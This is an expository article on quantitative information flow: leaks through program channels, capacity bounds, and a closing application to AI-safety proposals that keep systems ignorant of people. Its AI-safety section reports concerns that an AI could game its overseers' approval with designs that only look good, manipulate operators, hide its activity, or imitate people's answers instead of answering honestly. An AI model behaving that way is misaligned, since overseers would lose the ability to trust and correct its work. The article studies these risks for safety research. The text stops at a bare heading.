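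After several steps, an observation and the final state may no longer be independent. If Strict's old password was A and the onlooker sees B, the new password must be C. No single step could produce this pattern, so some programs cannot be reduced to one leak followed by one update.

But a secret Z outside the program can be correlated only with the program's initial data, because the program never accesses Z. To find the leak about Z, we can therefore sum the probabilities over all final states, keeping only the link between the initial state and the observations. This link is the channel that the program induces. Multiplying K by this channel gives the leak about Z, as with fixed data.

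For Lax and Strict, the first step changes the password and the second leaks a letter, so the induced channel is the product MC. The table gives the probability that the onlooker sees each letter.

| Old password | Lax: A | Lax: B | Lax: C | Strict: A | Strict: B | Strict: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

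Lax's rows are identical, so his channel leaks nothing about the old password. The largest entries in the three columns of Strict's channel add up to 3/2, and multiplying that by the prior of 1/3 gives the 1/2 found above.

An imperfect correlation also leaks information. Suppose the onlooker thinks that Strict's Twitter password is his old Facebook password with probability 0.8, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. Each row of K then has one entry of 0.8 and two of 0.1. Multiplying K by Strict's channel gives 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.45 on the diagonal, so the onlooker guesses the Twitter password correctly 45% of the time. With no correlation, every entry of K would be 1/3 and the onlooker's chance would stay at 1/3.

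The induced channel can be hard to compute for a long program, because it needs a column for every possible sequence of observations. A loop that leaks one yes-or-no answer per round has over a million such sequences after 20 rounds. Bordenabe and colleagues also give an upper limit on the leak that takes much less computation and does not require the full table.

### Equal programs that are not interchangeable

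Strict and Lax leave the new password equally hard to guess only because the old one was equally likely to be any letter. If the onlooker knew that both old passwords were A, he would also know that Strict's new one was not A. Other pairs of programs match for every prior. For example, one program sets X to 0, and another reveals X and then sets it to 0. Both always end with X at 0, so nobody has anything left to guess about X. But if an earlier line had copied X into another variable, Z, the second program would reveal Z completely and the first would reveal nothing.

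McIver, Morgan and Rabehaja give a more natural example in *Algebra for Quantitative Information Flow*. A loop subtracts 2 from X for as long as X is greater than 1, and an attacker can count the rounds by timing the program. If X starts as any whole number from 0 to 7 with equal probability, it ends as 0 or 1. An attacker who counts three rounds learns that X started as 6 or 7, but its final value is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Judged only by what it leaks about the final value of X, the loop is as secure as a single instruction that replaces X with its remainder after division by 2.

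If the program begins by copying X into Z, the loop and the single instruction are no longer equally secure. An attacker who counts three rounds of the loop knows that Z is 6 or 7, and every other count also leaves exactly two possibilities. The loop raises the chance of guessing Z from 1/8 to 1/2, even though it never uses Z, while the single instruction leaves the chance at 1/8.

The difference arises because the loop destroys information about where X started. McIver and colleagues also describe a program that adds 1 to X, reveals whether the result is odd, and then doubles it. If X starts as 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, it ends as 2, 4 or 6. Each final value corresponds to exactly one initial value, so whatever the attacker learns about one applies equally to the other. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/3 to 2/3 for both the final X and any copy of the original. An analysis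 of final values would detect the leak in programs like this.

Bordenabe and colleagues find it remarkable that two equal programs can become unequal because of variables that appear in neither. In school algebra, x + x equals 2x whatever the value of z. This is also a practical problem because programmers routinely replace one piece of code with another that does the same job. The replacement is safe only if the two pieces remain equivalent inside a larger program, which the programmers may never have seen.

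The solution is to track pairs of initial and final values. For example, X might start one round of the subtraction loop as 0, 1, 2 or 3. If an attacker sees that X was greater than 1, the possible pairs are (2, 0) and (3, 1), equally likely. If the attacker sees that X was at most 1, the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The initial values differ between the two cases, but the final values are the same, which is why an analysis of final values found no leak.

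Bordenabe and colleagues prove that these pairs are sufficient. If one program is at least as secure as another for every gain function on pairs, it remains so when any other variable is added, however that variable is correlated with the data. The converse also holds, so the test is no stricter than necessary. If some gain function on pairs separates two programs, one can construct a correlated secret that separates them under ordinary one-try guessing, much as in Bordenabe and Smith's result for channels. A programmer can therefore compare two pieces of code using only the variables in them, without considering what else might be correlated with those variables.

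This shows only which of the two programs is safer, and both may still be unsafe. Many pairs of programs cannot be ranked this way.

### A leak during encryption

Bordenabe and colleagues apply the method to a public-key encryption routine that raises a number B to a secret power E, which is the key. Multiplying B by itself E times would take far too long, so the routine repeatedly halves E, dropping any remainder. Whenever there is a remainder, it multiplies the running result by the current B. It then squares B before the next halving. For E = 13, the values of E are 13, 6, 3 and 1, with remainders 1, 0, 1 and 1. Reading the remainders backwards gives 1101, which is 13 in binary.

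An attacker who can detect the extra multiplications, for example from the time or power they use, therefore learns the whole key. E is always 0 by the end, so an analysis of final values would show nothing left to protect, even though the key is still in use for other messages. Bordenabe and colleagues add that other keys may be at risk, because researchers had found that supposedly unrelated keys sometimes shared the prime numbers used to generate them.

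A known defence is to vary the divisor. In each round, the program secretly picks 2, 3 or 5 at random and divides E by that number instead of always by 2. The attacker still sees whether there was a remainder, but not which divisor the program used. If E is 6, dividing by 2 or 3 leaves no remainder and dividing by 5 does, so the same key can produce different observations.

Bordenabe and colleagues treated the loop as a hidden Markov model with a fixed number of rounds and computed the capacity of the resulting channel, which is reached when all keys are equally likely. The table gives some of their results in bits leaked.

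| Divisors | 4-bit key | 5-bit key | 6-bit key | 8-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 or 3 | 2.80 | 3.32 | 3.83 | 4.88 |
| 2, 3 or 5 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 2.92 | 3.51 |

The probabilities behind these figures show more clearly how well the defence works. An attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing an 8-bit key without any observations, and is certain to guess it after watching the original routine. With two divisors the chance is about 11.5%, and with three it is about 4.4%, which is still about 11 times the chance without observations. With three divisors, the share of the key that leaks falls from 55% at 4 bits to 44% at 8 bits, but the number of leaked bits grows. Real keys have hundreds or thousands of bits, so these results show that the defence helps, but not how much of a real key it would protect. The same figures are also upper bounds on the leak about any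 other key correlated with this one.

In 2017 the same researchers extended the analysis to distributed secrets, where a system holds related secrets in several places and a program updates only some of them. The password example shows that updating more of them is not always safer. After the same glimpse, the onlooker can guess Lax's Twitter password one time in three if he leaves it alone, but half the time if he changes it to match his new Facebook password.

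## How large the leak can be when the correlation is unknown

Calculating the leak about Z requires the correlation matrix K. A designer often lacks K because nobody has measured the correlation or even discovered it. In 2014 Alvim and colleagues proved that the channel C alone sets an upper limit on the leak. Later work showed that some secret always reaches this limit, so no lower limit holds for every secret.

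### Two upper limits

Suppose ten people work in a building, nine on the ground floor and one upstairs. One of them has made a phone call, and each is equally likely to be the caller. A sensor reports which floor the call came from and is right two times in three. The input X is the floor, and the output Y is the sensor's reading.

| Floor | Prior | Channel, "ground" | Channel, "upstairs" | Joint, "ground" | Joint, "upstairs" |
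|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground | 9/10 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18/30 | 9/30 |
| upstairs | 1/10 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/30 | 2/30 |

The ground floor is the best guess after either reading. It is right with probability 18/30 + 9/30 = 9/10, the same as before the reading, so the one-try leakage about the floor is zero. This does not show that the sensor is harmless. Its capacity is not zero, because the column maxima sum to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

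Alvim and colleagues prove that the leak about a correlated secret can exceed neither of the following:

- the leak through K alone, which is what the observer would learn about Z by seeing the input itself
- the capacity of C, whatever K may be

The limit from K holds because an observer who knows the floor can imitate the sensor. They can roll a die, name the true floor on a roll of 1 to 4 and the other floor on a 5 or 6, and then guess as they would have from a real reading. An observer who knows the floor can therefore guess at least as well as one who sees only the reading. This is Blackwell's condition again, since KC is K followed by further processing.

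The limit from C takes slightly more work. Each row of KC is a weighted average of the rows of C, with weights taken from K. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no entry in a column of KC exceeds the maximum of the same column in C. The chance of a correct guess after the output therefore satisfies

Σ_y max_z p(z) · (KC)(z, y) ≤ max_z p(z) · Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

The right-hand side is the chance of guessing correctly before seeing the output, multiplied by the sum of the column maxima, and it does not contain K.

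This argument covers one-try guessing. For other gain functions, Alvim and colleagues use the fact that any leak about Z is also a leak about X under some gain function. An earlier result, which they call the Miracle Theorem, shows that the leak about X cannot exceed the capacity under any gain function or prior.

The people in the building have other secrets besides which floor they are on. Suppose that five of the ten are left-handed, including the one upstairs, and that the ten work in five pairs, so one pair is split between the floors. The table gives the observer's chance of a correct guess about the caller.

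| Secret | Before the reading | After the reading | Leakage factor | Factor if the observer saw the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Left- or right-handed | 0.500 | 0.533 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| The pair | 0.200 | 0.233 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| The person | 0.100 | 0.133 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The last column shows the limit from K, and the limit from C is 1.33 in every row. K gives the lower limit for handedness, while C gives the lower limit for the pair and the person. If someone discovers next year that people on different floors prefer different brands of coffee, the sensor's old readings will start to leak information about coffee, but by a factor of no more than 1.33.

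Both limits depend on the chain Z → X → Y, so they would not cover a sensor that also picked up the caller's voice.

### A secret that reaches the limit

The last row of the table reaches the capacity. Before the reading, each person has probability 1/10. If the reading is "ground", the observer names anyone on the ground floor, and the chance of getting that reading and guessing correctly is 1/10 × 2/3 = 2/30. If it is "upstairs", the observer names the person upstairs, which adds another 2/30. The total is 4/30, or about 0.133, which is 4/3 times the original chance.

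After the reading "upstairs", the probability that the call came from the ground floor is still 9/11. Nine people share that probability, so each has 1/11, while the person upstairs has 2/11. The reading therefore changes the best guess about the caller even though it is too weak to change the best guess about the floor.

Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that every channel has such secrets. He turned the 2014 limit into an exact formula for the largest possible Dalenius leakage:

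log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x, y), where x ranges over the inputs that can occur.

The probabilities of the inputs do not affect the formula's result, except that an input with probability zero drops out. The leak about the floor itself depends heavily on how the ten people are distributed, but the worst leak about a correlated secret is 4/3 for any building with someone on each floor.

To prove the formula, Mestel takes a line of length 1 and gives each input a stretch as long as its probability. He then cuts the line into 2ⁿ equal pieces, ignoring where the stretches begin and end. The secret is the piece on which a random point falls, so all its values are equally likely. Once the pieces are short enough, every input has at least one piece that lies entirely inside its stretch. That piece occurs only with that input, so its row in KC copies the input's row in C. An observer who sees y can then guess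 a piece inside the stretch of the input most likely to produce y, and so reach the success rate set by the column maximum.

In the building, the ground floor's stretch runs from 0 to 0.9, and the upstairs stretch runs from 0.9 to 1. With eight equal pieces, the last runs from 0.875 to 1, so a fifth of its length is on the ground floor. It produces the reading "upstairs" with probability 1/5 × 1/3 + 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.6, so the leakage factor is 2/3 + 0.6, about 1.27. With sixteen pieces, the last one lies entirely upstairs and the factor is 4/3. Ten pieces also give 4/3, because the boundary at 0.9 falls exactly between two pieces.

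The capacity counts rare inputs in full, so an input that almost never occurs can raise it. Suppose the building also has a cellar, from which one call in a billion comes, and the sensor always reports such calls as "ground". The maximum of the "ground" column rises from 2/3 to 1, and the capacity rises from 4/3 to 5/3. To reach this new limit, a secret must have a value that occurs only with the cellar and is at least as likely as any other value. No value of that secret can then have a probability above one in a billion. At best, the observer's chance of guessing the secret rises from one in a billion to five in three billion, so the limit is correct but describes a gain that hardly anyone would care about.

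### Maximal leakage

The information theorists Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reached the same formula in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, where they wanted to measure leakage through side channels, which are outputs of a system that its designer did not intend. One of their examples is Secure Shell, a protocol for logging in to remote computers that sends each keystroke separately. An eavesdropper cannot read the encrypted keystrokes but can time them, and the gap between "k" and "a" is much shorter than the gap between "9" and "k". The paper cites earlier work that used such timings to reduce the search for a password by a factor of at least 250.

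Here the input is the timing and the secret is the password. Their relationship is so complicated that a designer may as well treat it as unknown. Issa and colleagues therefore consider every secret that is connected to the output only through the input. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any such secret. Mestel calculated this quantity. Issa and colleagues had presented parts of their work in 2016, and they note that computer security researchers already used the name "maximal leakage" for the capacity, which that field had defined in terms of guessing the input itself.

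They construct the worst secret slightly differently, by "shattering" each input into shards that are each as likely as the rarest input. Inputs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give nine shards and one, which correspond to the ten people in the building. In the cancer test described earlier, one person in 125 had the disease, so there are 124 shards and one, which could represent the 125 residents of a village where one person has cancer. If someone tests a random resident and publishes the result, an observer who knows everyone's health has a 1.46% chance of naming the person tested, up from 0.8%, a factor of 1.83. Yet the result never changes the best guess about whether that person has cancer.

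A rarer input requires smaller shards, so more of them are needed. No fixed number of values is therefore enough for every prior, even when the input is only yes or no.

The example of the person in the building also shows why the definition must include secrets that the input does not determine. Issa and colleagues point out that if one input remains at least 50% likely after every output, no function of the input becomes easier to guess. The probability of the ground floor never falls below 9/11, so a designer could check every fact that follows from the floor and find no leak. The leak is about who made the call, which the floor does not determine.

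They also found that the maximum is the same for an observer with any fixed number of guesses. With three guesses, the chance of naming the caller rises only from 9/30 to 10/30, but a more detailed secret restores the full factor. If each person has three phones and the secret is which phone the caller used, three guesses succeed with probability 3/30 before the reading and 4/30 after it. Allowing any non-negative gain function does not raise the maximum either. If a guess only has to be close, as with a home address, the leak still cannot exceed the maximum, but it can reach it when there is enough room for many well-separated locations.

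The observer may also wait for the output before deciding which secret to pursue. This seems like a considerable advantage, but Issa and colleagues show that it does not raise the maximum. For any secret and any single output y, the probability of the best guess can grow by at most

max_x C(x, y) / p(y).

For the reading "upstairs", the limit is 2/3 divided by 11/30, or 20/11. The probability of the best guess about the person grows by exactly that factor, from 1/10 to 2/11. For "ground", the limit is 20/19. Weighted by how often the two readings occur, these limits average 4/3. Unlike the average, the limit for a single output depends on the prior, because it is divided by p(y), which is small for rare outputs.

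Observers often have other information as well. If two outputs depend on the same input and are otherwise independent, together they leak at most the sum of their separate leakages in bits. Two sensors in the building would therefore have a combined factor of at most 4/3 × 4/3 = 16/9. The exact value is still 4/3, because the two readings cancel out when they disagree. With three sensors it is 40/27, about 1.48. The factor can never exceed 2, however many sensors there are, because a channel with two possible inputs cannot more than double the chance of guessing anything. The same limit applies to a channel with two possible outputs.

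A designer can use these limits to compare systems without knowing K. Issa and colleagues compare two ways of disguising keystroke times, in a model where keystrokes arrive at random at a steady average rate. One method delays each keystroke by a random time, and the other stores keystrokes and releases them at regular intervals. For someone who types five keys a second, with an average delay of 0.2 seconds in both cases, the maximal leakage is about 14.4 bits per second with random delays and 10.8 with regular releases. Both numbers are large, and the method with the lower maximal leakage could still leak more about a particular password.

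### Why mutual information behaves differently

The traditional measure of leakage is Shannon's mutual information, the average number of bits by which an output reduces an observer's uncertainty. Under this measure, a correlated secret Z never leaks more through the output Y than the input X does: if Z → X → Y, then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A designer could therefore measure the leak about the input under its actual prior and use it as an upper limit for every such secret.

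In the building, the mutual information between the floor and the reading is about 0.030 bits. It is the same between the person and the reading, because the person determines the floor. One-try leakage is zero bits for the floor and 0.415 bits for the person. The measures differ because mutual information reflects every change in the probabilities, including the fall in the ground floor's probability from 90% to 82%. That fall doesn't affect one-try leakage about the floor, because the best guess stays the same, but it does change the best guess about the person.

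This makes mutual information look safer, but its limit is in a unit that is a poor measure of how much guessing improves. Someone who treated 0.030 bits as a guessing factor would expect the reading to improve the observer's chance of naming the caller by about 2%, when it improves that chance by 33%. No fixed safety margin solves the problem, because Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be larger by any factor. For example, if a building's two floors are equally likely and a sensor is right 51% of the time, its mutual information is about 0.0003 bits and its maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly 99 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the sensor's accuracy approaches 50%.

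They also repeat Smith's example of how far mutual information and maximal leakage can diverge. One program prints a random 64-bit key in full whenever the key is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the key's first nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the first program leaks slightly less, 8.17 bits compared with 9. But it reveals the whole key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. The maximal leakage is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second.

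### Gain functions as correlations

Smith used the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) in his 2014 slides to explain why gain functions and correlated secrets are interchangeable. Bordenabe and Smith published their proof of the equivalence two years later.

The observer's expected gain involves four tables:

- D has the prior probabilities of the inputs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
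- C is the channel.
- S is the observer's strategy, which gives the probability of making each guess w after each output y.
- G gives the value of each guess for each input.

Their product DCSG has a row and a column for each input. The diagonal entry for x is

Σ_y Σ_w D(x, x) · C(x, y) · S(y, w) · G(w, x),

which is the part of the expected gain that comes from cases where the input is x. The trace adds these parts together, so the observer's best expected gain is the largest value of tr(DCSG) over all strategies S.

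Moving the last matrix in a product to the front does not change the trace, so tr(DCSG) = tr(GDCS). Each term in the sum follows a loop from an input to an output, then to a guess, and back to the input, and the total is the same wherever the loop starts. The second arrangement puts G next to D. Once rescaled, GD is the joint distribution that turns a gain function into a correlated secret, W. The only payoff left is a reward of 1 for guessing W correctly. The leakage factor is unchanged because the rescaling affects the gain equally before and after the output is seen.

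In the building, suppose a correct guess of "upstairs" is worth 1 and a correct guess of "ground" is worth 1/9. Before the reading, either guess has an expected gain of 1/10. Afterwards, the best expected gain is 9/10 × 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/10 × 2/3 = 4/30. These are the same figures as for naming the person, because an observer who is right about the ground floor and then names someone there at random has a 1/9 chance of naming the caller. In the village, a correct guess of "no cancer" is worth 1/124 for the same reason, since there are 124 healthy residents.

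Issa and colleagues criticise the work on gain functions because it gives no practical meaning to the gain function that produces the maximum. The equivalence shows that this function does have a practical meaning, since every such function describes plain guessing about some correlated secret.

However, the secret from the trace argument may require a different prior on the inputs, as it did for the cancer test. In this example, both nonzero entries of GD are 1/10, so each becomes 1/2 after rescaling. W then has two equally likely values, and the floors are equally likely too, so the secret suits a building with as many people upstairs as downstairs. Shattering keeps the actual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but needs ten values. This difference matters to a designer who knows how common each input is and wants to use that knowledge.

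### How realistic the worst case is

The limit matters for real secrets, even though cutting inputs into equal pieces may seem contrived. In one common situation, the input is a fact about a person picked at random from a group, and the worst secret is an obvious one, who that person is. The leak then equals the capacity. Everyone starts with the same probability, and every input that can occur belongs to someone, so the observer can always name a person whose input best explains the output. The building and the village are both examples.

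The objection has more force for broader secrets, such as handedness. Bordenabe and Smith consider the case where the separate distributions of the secret and the input are known but the correlation between them may not be, and give techniques for computing stronger upper bounds on the leak.

In the building example, suppose the designer knows that 90% of calls come from the ground floor and that the secret has two equally likely values, but not how the two are related. The leak is largest when the person upstairs has one value for certain, as in the handedness example. The observer then guesses right-handed after "ground" and left-handed after "upstairs", and the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.533. The factor is therefore at most 16/15. A designer who knew nothing about the secret would have to assume 4/3.

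In the earlier table, the chance of a correct guess rises by 0.033 for handedness, for the pair and for the person. The factor by which it rises is larger for the person only because the observer starts with a smaller chance. When 90% of calls come from the ground floor, the chance of guessing any secret in one try can rise by no more than 0.033, whatever the secret's correlation with the floor.

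General limits on the difference are less precise. If we know only that the factor is at most 4/3, a result of Issa and colleagues implies that the chance of a correct guess rises by at most 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Alvim and colleagues give a limit that also uses the prior. For a channel with two inputs and two outputs, it is 2a(1 − a)d, where a is the probability of one input and d is the difference between the two rows in either column. In the building, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.06. This limit covers one-try guessing about every correlated secret, and any gain function whose payoffs for a given guess differ by no more than 1. A designer concerned about the actual increase in the observer's success can therefore get a much lower limit by using the prior.

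The capacity is less useful for limiting the leak when someone poses a technical problem. If the solver reads the whole problem and there are 1,000 possible problems, the capacity limits the leak to a factor of 1,000. But if the most common purpose accounts for 40% of all requests, the factor is already limited to 2.5, because the chance of guessing the purpose correctly starts at 40% and cannot exceed 100%. The limit from K doesn't help either, because it equals the leak when the solver sees the whole input. Estimating the leak then requires evidence about which purposes lead to which problems.

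The capacity is more useful if the asker restricts what the solver can see. If every request must take one of four standard forms, with nothing else attached, one request can at most quadruple the solver's chance of guessing the purpose. If the solver had a one in a hundred chance before the request, it would have at most a four in a hundred chance afterward, even if it knows of correlations that the asker has never considered.

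## What a technical problem says about its purpose

A solver that reads a whole technical problem sees the input X itself, so what it can infer about the asker's purpose depends on the correlation matrix K. This is a difficulty for proposals to make AI safer by keeping it ignorant of people, because people still choose the problems even if developers leave people out of the training data.

### AI without models of people

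Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the general case for such systems in *Thoughts on Human Models* (February 2019). They use "human model" to mean any model of what people want, approve of or do, such as a program that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. They ask researchers to put more effort into methods that work without human models, alongside methods that use them. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* went further and advised beginning to prioritise methods that work without human models.

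Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers test it on invented city data before trusting it with the real city. If the AI knows about transport but not about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it can also accurately predict what the engineers will approve, it may have found a design that looks good to them but works badly. The engineers would struggle to notice, because their approval is the test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of knowledge.

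Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that programming mistakes are less dangerous in a system that knows little about human preferences. An error that reverses the system's objective does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns what people want. An accurate model of people would help a faulty system manipulate its operators or hide its activity from them. They also worry that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling people, who have goals, might produce parts of the system with goals of their own. They expect this last effect to be small, and they do not consider their arguments decisive.

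Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to trick people. The main limits he sees are that it could still create another model that reasons about more than technical subjects, and that it could not help with research on aligning AI with people, because its safety depends on not reasoning about them. He still thinks it could bring enormous economic benefits by solving problems such as protein folding.

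Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a related idea. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that may model minds only in approved, limited ways but can fully understand materials and technology. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A summary on Arbital compares the behaviorist genie to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's minds.

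A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. They also doubt that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers a narrower use of the idea. Developers want an AI to answer questions honestly, but it may learn to predict what a person would say, which can score equally well in training. Hiding information about people would make that prediction harder. The post argues that some information will inevitably leak, since anything people have made is a clue to how they think. Moderate leakage might be harmless, but the post expresses distrust of any method that depends on keeping fixed facts from an increasingly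 sophisticated system.

### Information that comes with the problem

Kumar and Garrabrant write that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Nobody can specify a transit system without describing what passengers need. They add that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designer has tuned a puzzle to represent a human problem. An engineer does this when turning a practical need into a technical question.

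The Arbital entry does not discuss posed problems directly, but one of its requirements would cover them. The designers might need a reliable way to detect when the AI is modelling a person or anything that people have partly affected, which includes any problem that a person writes. An AI that considers why a specification requires a certain tolerance is already reasoning about the person who wrote it. Hubinger's account of STEM AI does not address whether the problems carry information about people.

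None of these sources estimates the size of the leak. They mainly concern what people in general are like, which is hard to treat as a secret in the information-theoretic sense. According to a comment on the 2021 post, testers could check that a system holds no information about something by training an adversary to extract it from the system's internal states, but the test works only if the adversary does not already know the answer. For facts about people in general, that would require repeating the whole training process in worlds where humans are different, which nobody can do. The purpose of a request is easier to study because it varies between askers. Testers can collect problems from askers whose purposes they know, withhold the purposes from the adversary, and count its correct guesses.

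### Three purposes and three problems

The following invented example applies the earlier calculation to purposes. As before, Z is the purpose, X is the problem and Y is what the system sees. The asker is building an aircraft, a power station or a water plant, and asks about one problem, which involves airflow, heat or a membrane. The table gives the prior on purposes and the matrix K.

| Purpose | Prior | Airflow | Heat | Membrane |
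|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| power station | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| water plant | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The system reads the whole problem, so the cascade KC is simply K, and Bayes' rule gives these posteriors.

| Problem seen | How often | Aircraft | Power station | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airflow | 0.375 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| heat | 0.375 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
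| membrane | 0.25 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Before seeing a problem, the system's best guess is "aircraft", which is right half the time. Afterwards, its overall chance of guessing correctly is

0.375 × 2/3 + 0.375 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 3/4 = 0.6875.

The leakage factor is 0.6875 ÷ 0.5 = 1.375, or about 0.46 bits.

The whole gain in accuracy comes from the membrane problem. An airflow or heat problem makes it more likely that the asker is building an aircraft, but that was already the system's best guess. A membrane problem rules out an aircraft and changes the best guess to "water plant", which is right three times in four.

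The gain also depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose the observer only wants to know whether the asker is building a power station. The best guess is "no" before the problem arrives, and it is still "no" whichever of the three problems arrives, so the one-try leakage is zero.

The theorems guarantee that no solver can do better than 0.6875 if the table is correct and the purpose affects what the solver sees only through the problem. They also guarantee that hiding part of the problem cannot increase the leak. They do not supply the table, so applying them to real requests means assuming that purposes fall into a known list, that K stays roughly the same from one asker to another, and that someone can estimate it. A particular AI system may also guess worse than the table allows, or never try. The theorems do not address whether a correct guess would do any harm.

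### Why purposes lead to particular problems

K has a pattern because people usually ask for what will help them decide or act. A listener who knows this can infer the goal behind a question. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into formal models of questioners and answerers. The models use the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose their words for the effect on a listener, and listeners interpret the words by reasoning about that choice.

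A simple model of this kind has two steps. Let u(z, x) be the value of an answer to problem x for someone with purpose z. The asker is more likely to choose problems with valuable answers:

K(z, x) is proportional to exp(α · u(z, x)).

The number α measures how strongly value affects the choice. At α = 0, the asker picks at random, and at very large values the asker almost always picks the most useful problem. The listener then applies Bayes' rule:

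p(z | x) is proportional to p(z) · K(z, x).

The invented K fits this model if each extra unit of value doubles the chance that someone poses a problem. For the power station, the airflow answer is worth one unit more than either of the others, which gives probabilities in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. For the water plant, the membrane answer is worth about 1.58 units more than the heat answer, which gives a ratio of about 3 : 1, since 2 to the power 1.58 is about 3. The zeros are for useless answers, which the asker never requests.

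With the same values, we can see how the leak changes when askers choose more or less carefully.

| How askers choose | Chance of guessing the purpose |
|---|---|
| at random among useful problems | 0.625 |
| one extra unit doubles the probability | 0.6875 |
| one extra unit quadruples the probability | 0.725 |
| always the most useful problem | 0.75 |

In this example, the more carefully askers pick what they need, the more they reveal. Askers who choose at random still reveal something, because some problems are useless for some purposes. Even perfectly careful askers can leave some doubt about their purpose, because an airflow problem is the best choice for a power station and one of the two best for an aircraft.

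Hawkins and colleagues compared their models with evidence about how people handle questions. The answerer models reproduced a known effect in psycholinguistics, in which people give more or less informative answers to the same question depending on what they think the questioner's goal is. The researchers then tested the questioner and answerer models together in a question-and-answer game, and a special case of the game helped to distinguish between versions of the models.

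This supports the idea that people infer goals and use them when answering. It does not show how well anyone can infer an engineering project from a technical question, because an ordinary exchange or a simple game has far fewer possible goals. When the inferred goal changes but the question stays the same, as in the psycholinguistic effect, the answerer must be relying on context as well as the question's words. In an analysis of leakage, that context belongs in X.

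Inferring the purpose of a technical question usually helps the person asking it. A solver who guesses that a membrane is for drinking water can warn against materials that would contaminate the water, even if the question mentioned only flow rate and pressure. A domain-restricted AI that avoids such guesses would not give this warning.

Whether training encourages a model to guess the purpose depends on how developers score the answers. If a problem is fully specified, the correct answer depends only on X, so knowing the purpose cannot improve the score. If the problem leaves something out, knowing the purpose helps fill the gap. Having people rate the answers would strengthen the incentive to guess, because people prefer answers that suit their purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal therefore requires people, or systems that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into complete technical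 specifications. This reduces the incentive to infer purposes, but the specifications remain correlated with the purposes because different purposes still produce different specifications.

### When the system does not know the correlation

A system without K cannot infer anything about the purpose from the problem. If it treats every purpose as equally likely to lead to a membrane question, then by Bayes' rule its posterior equals its prior. It still guesses "aircraft" and is right half the time.

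A mistaken K can be worse than having no K. Suppose the system has swapped the rows for the aircraft and the water plant. When it sees a membrane problem, it guesses "aircraft", which is never right, and its overall chance of success is at most 0.375.

The asker is protected only until the system learns K. Suppose the system has stored 1,000 problems in the expected proportions and guessed "aircraft" for all of them, so that it was right about 500 times. If it then learns K, it can guess again from the same records and be right about 688 times. The askers have revealed nothing new, and neither had the people who disclosed a favourite dish in Alvim and colleagues' example.

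Stored problems can also reveal the prior. Of the 1,000 problems, about 375 concern airflow, 375 heat and 250 membranes. If a, p and w are the shares of askers building aircraft, power stations and water plants, the airflow column of K gives 0.5a + 0.5p = 0.375, so a + p = 0.75 and w = 0.25. The membrane column gives 0.25p + 0.75w = 0.25, so p = 0.25 and a = 0.5. A system with access to K can therefore use the stored problems to calculate how common each purpose is. This is closer to the information that concerned Kumar and Garrabrant, because it describes what people as a group are trying to do.

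Records reveal even more if the system can tell which problems came from the same asker. If each asker poses two problems, chosen independently once the purpose is fixed, the chance of guessing the purpose correctly rises to about 0.80. Some pairs determine the purpose. An airflow problem rules out the water plant and a membrane problem rules out the aircraft, so an asker who poses both must be building a power station, even though neither problem alone makes that the best guess.

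A technical system may not remain ignorant of K for long. K describes what people ask, but much of it follows from ordinary engineering. Anyone who knows that membranes remove salt from water can infer that water plants have membrane problems more often than aircraft builders do. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Such an AI might not know what people use membranes for, but it would also lack knowledge that makes an engineering assistant useful. The 2021 post's warning about hiding fixed facts from an improving system applies especially here, because the system could derive many of those facts from its own subject.

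### General and specialised problems

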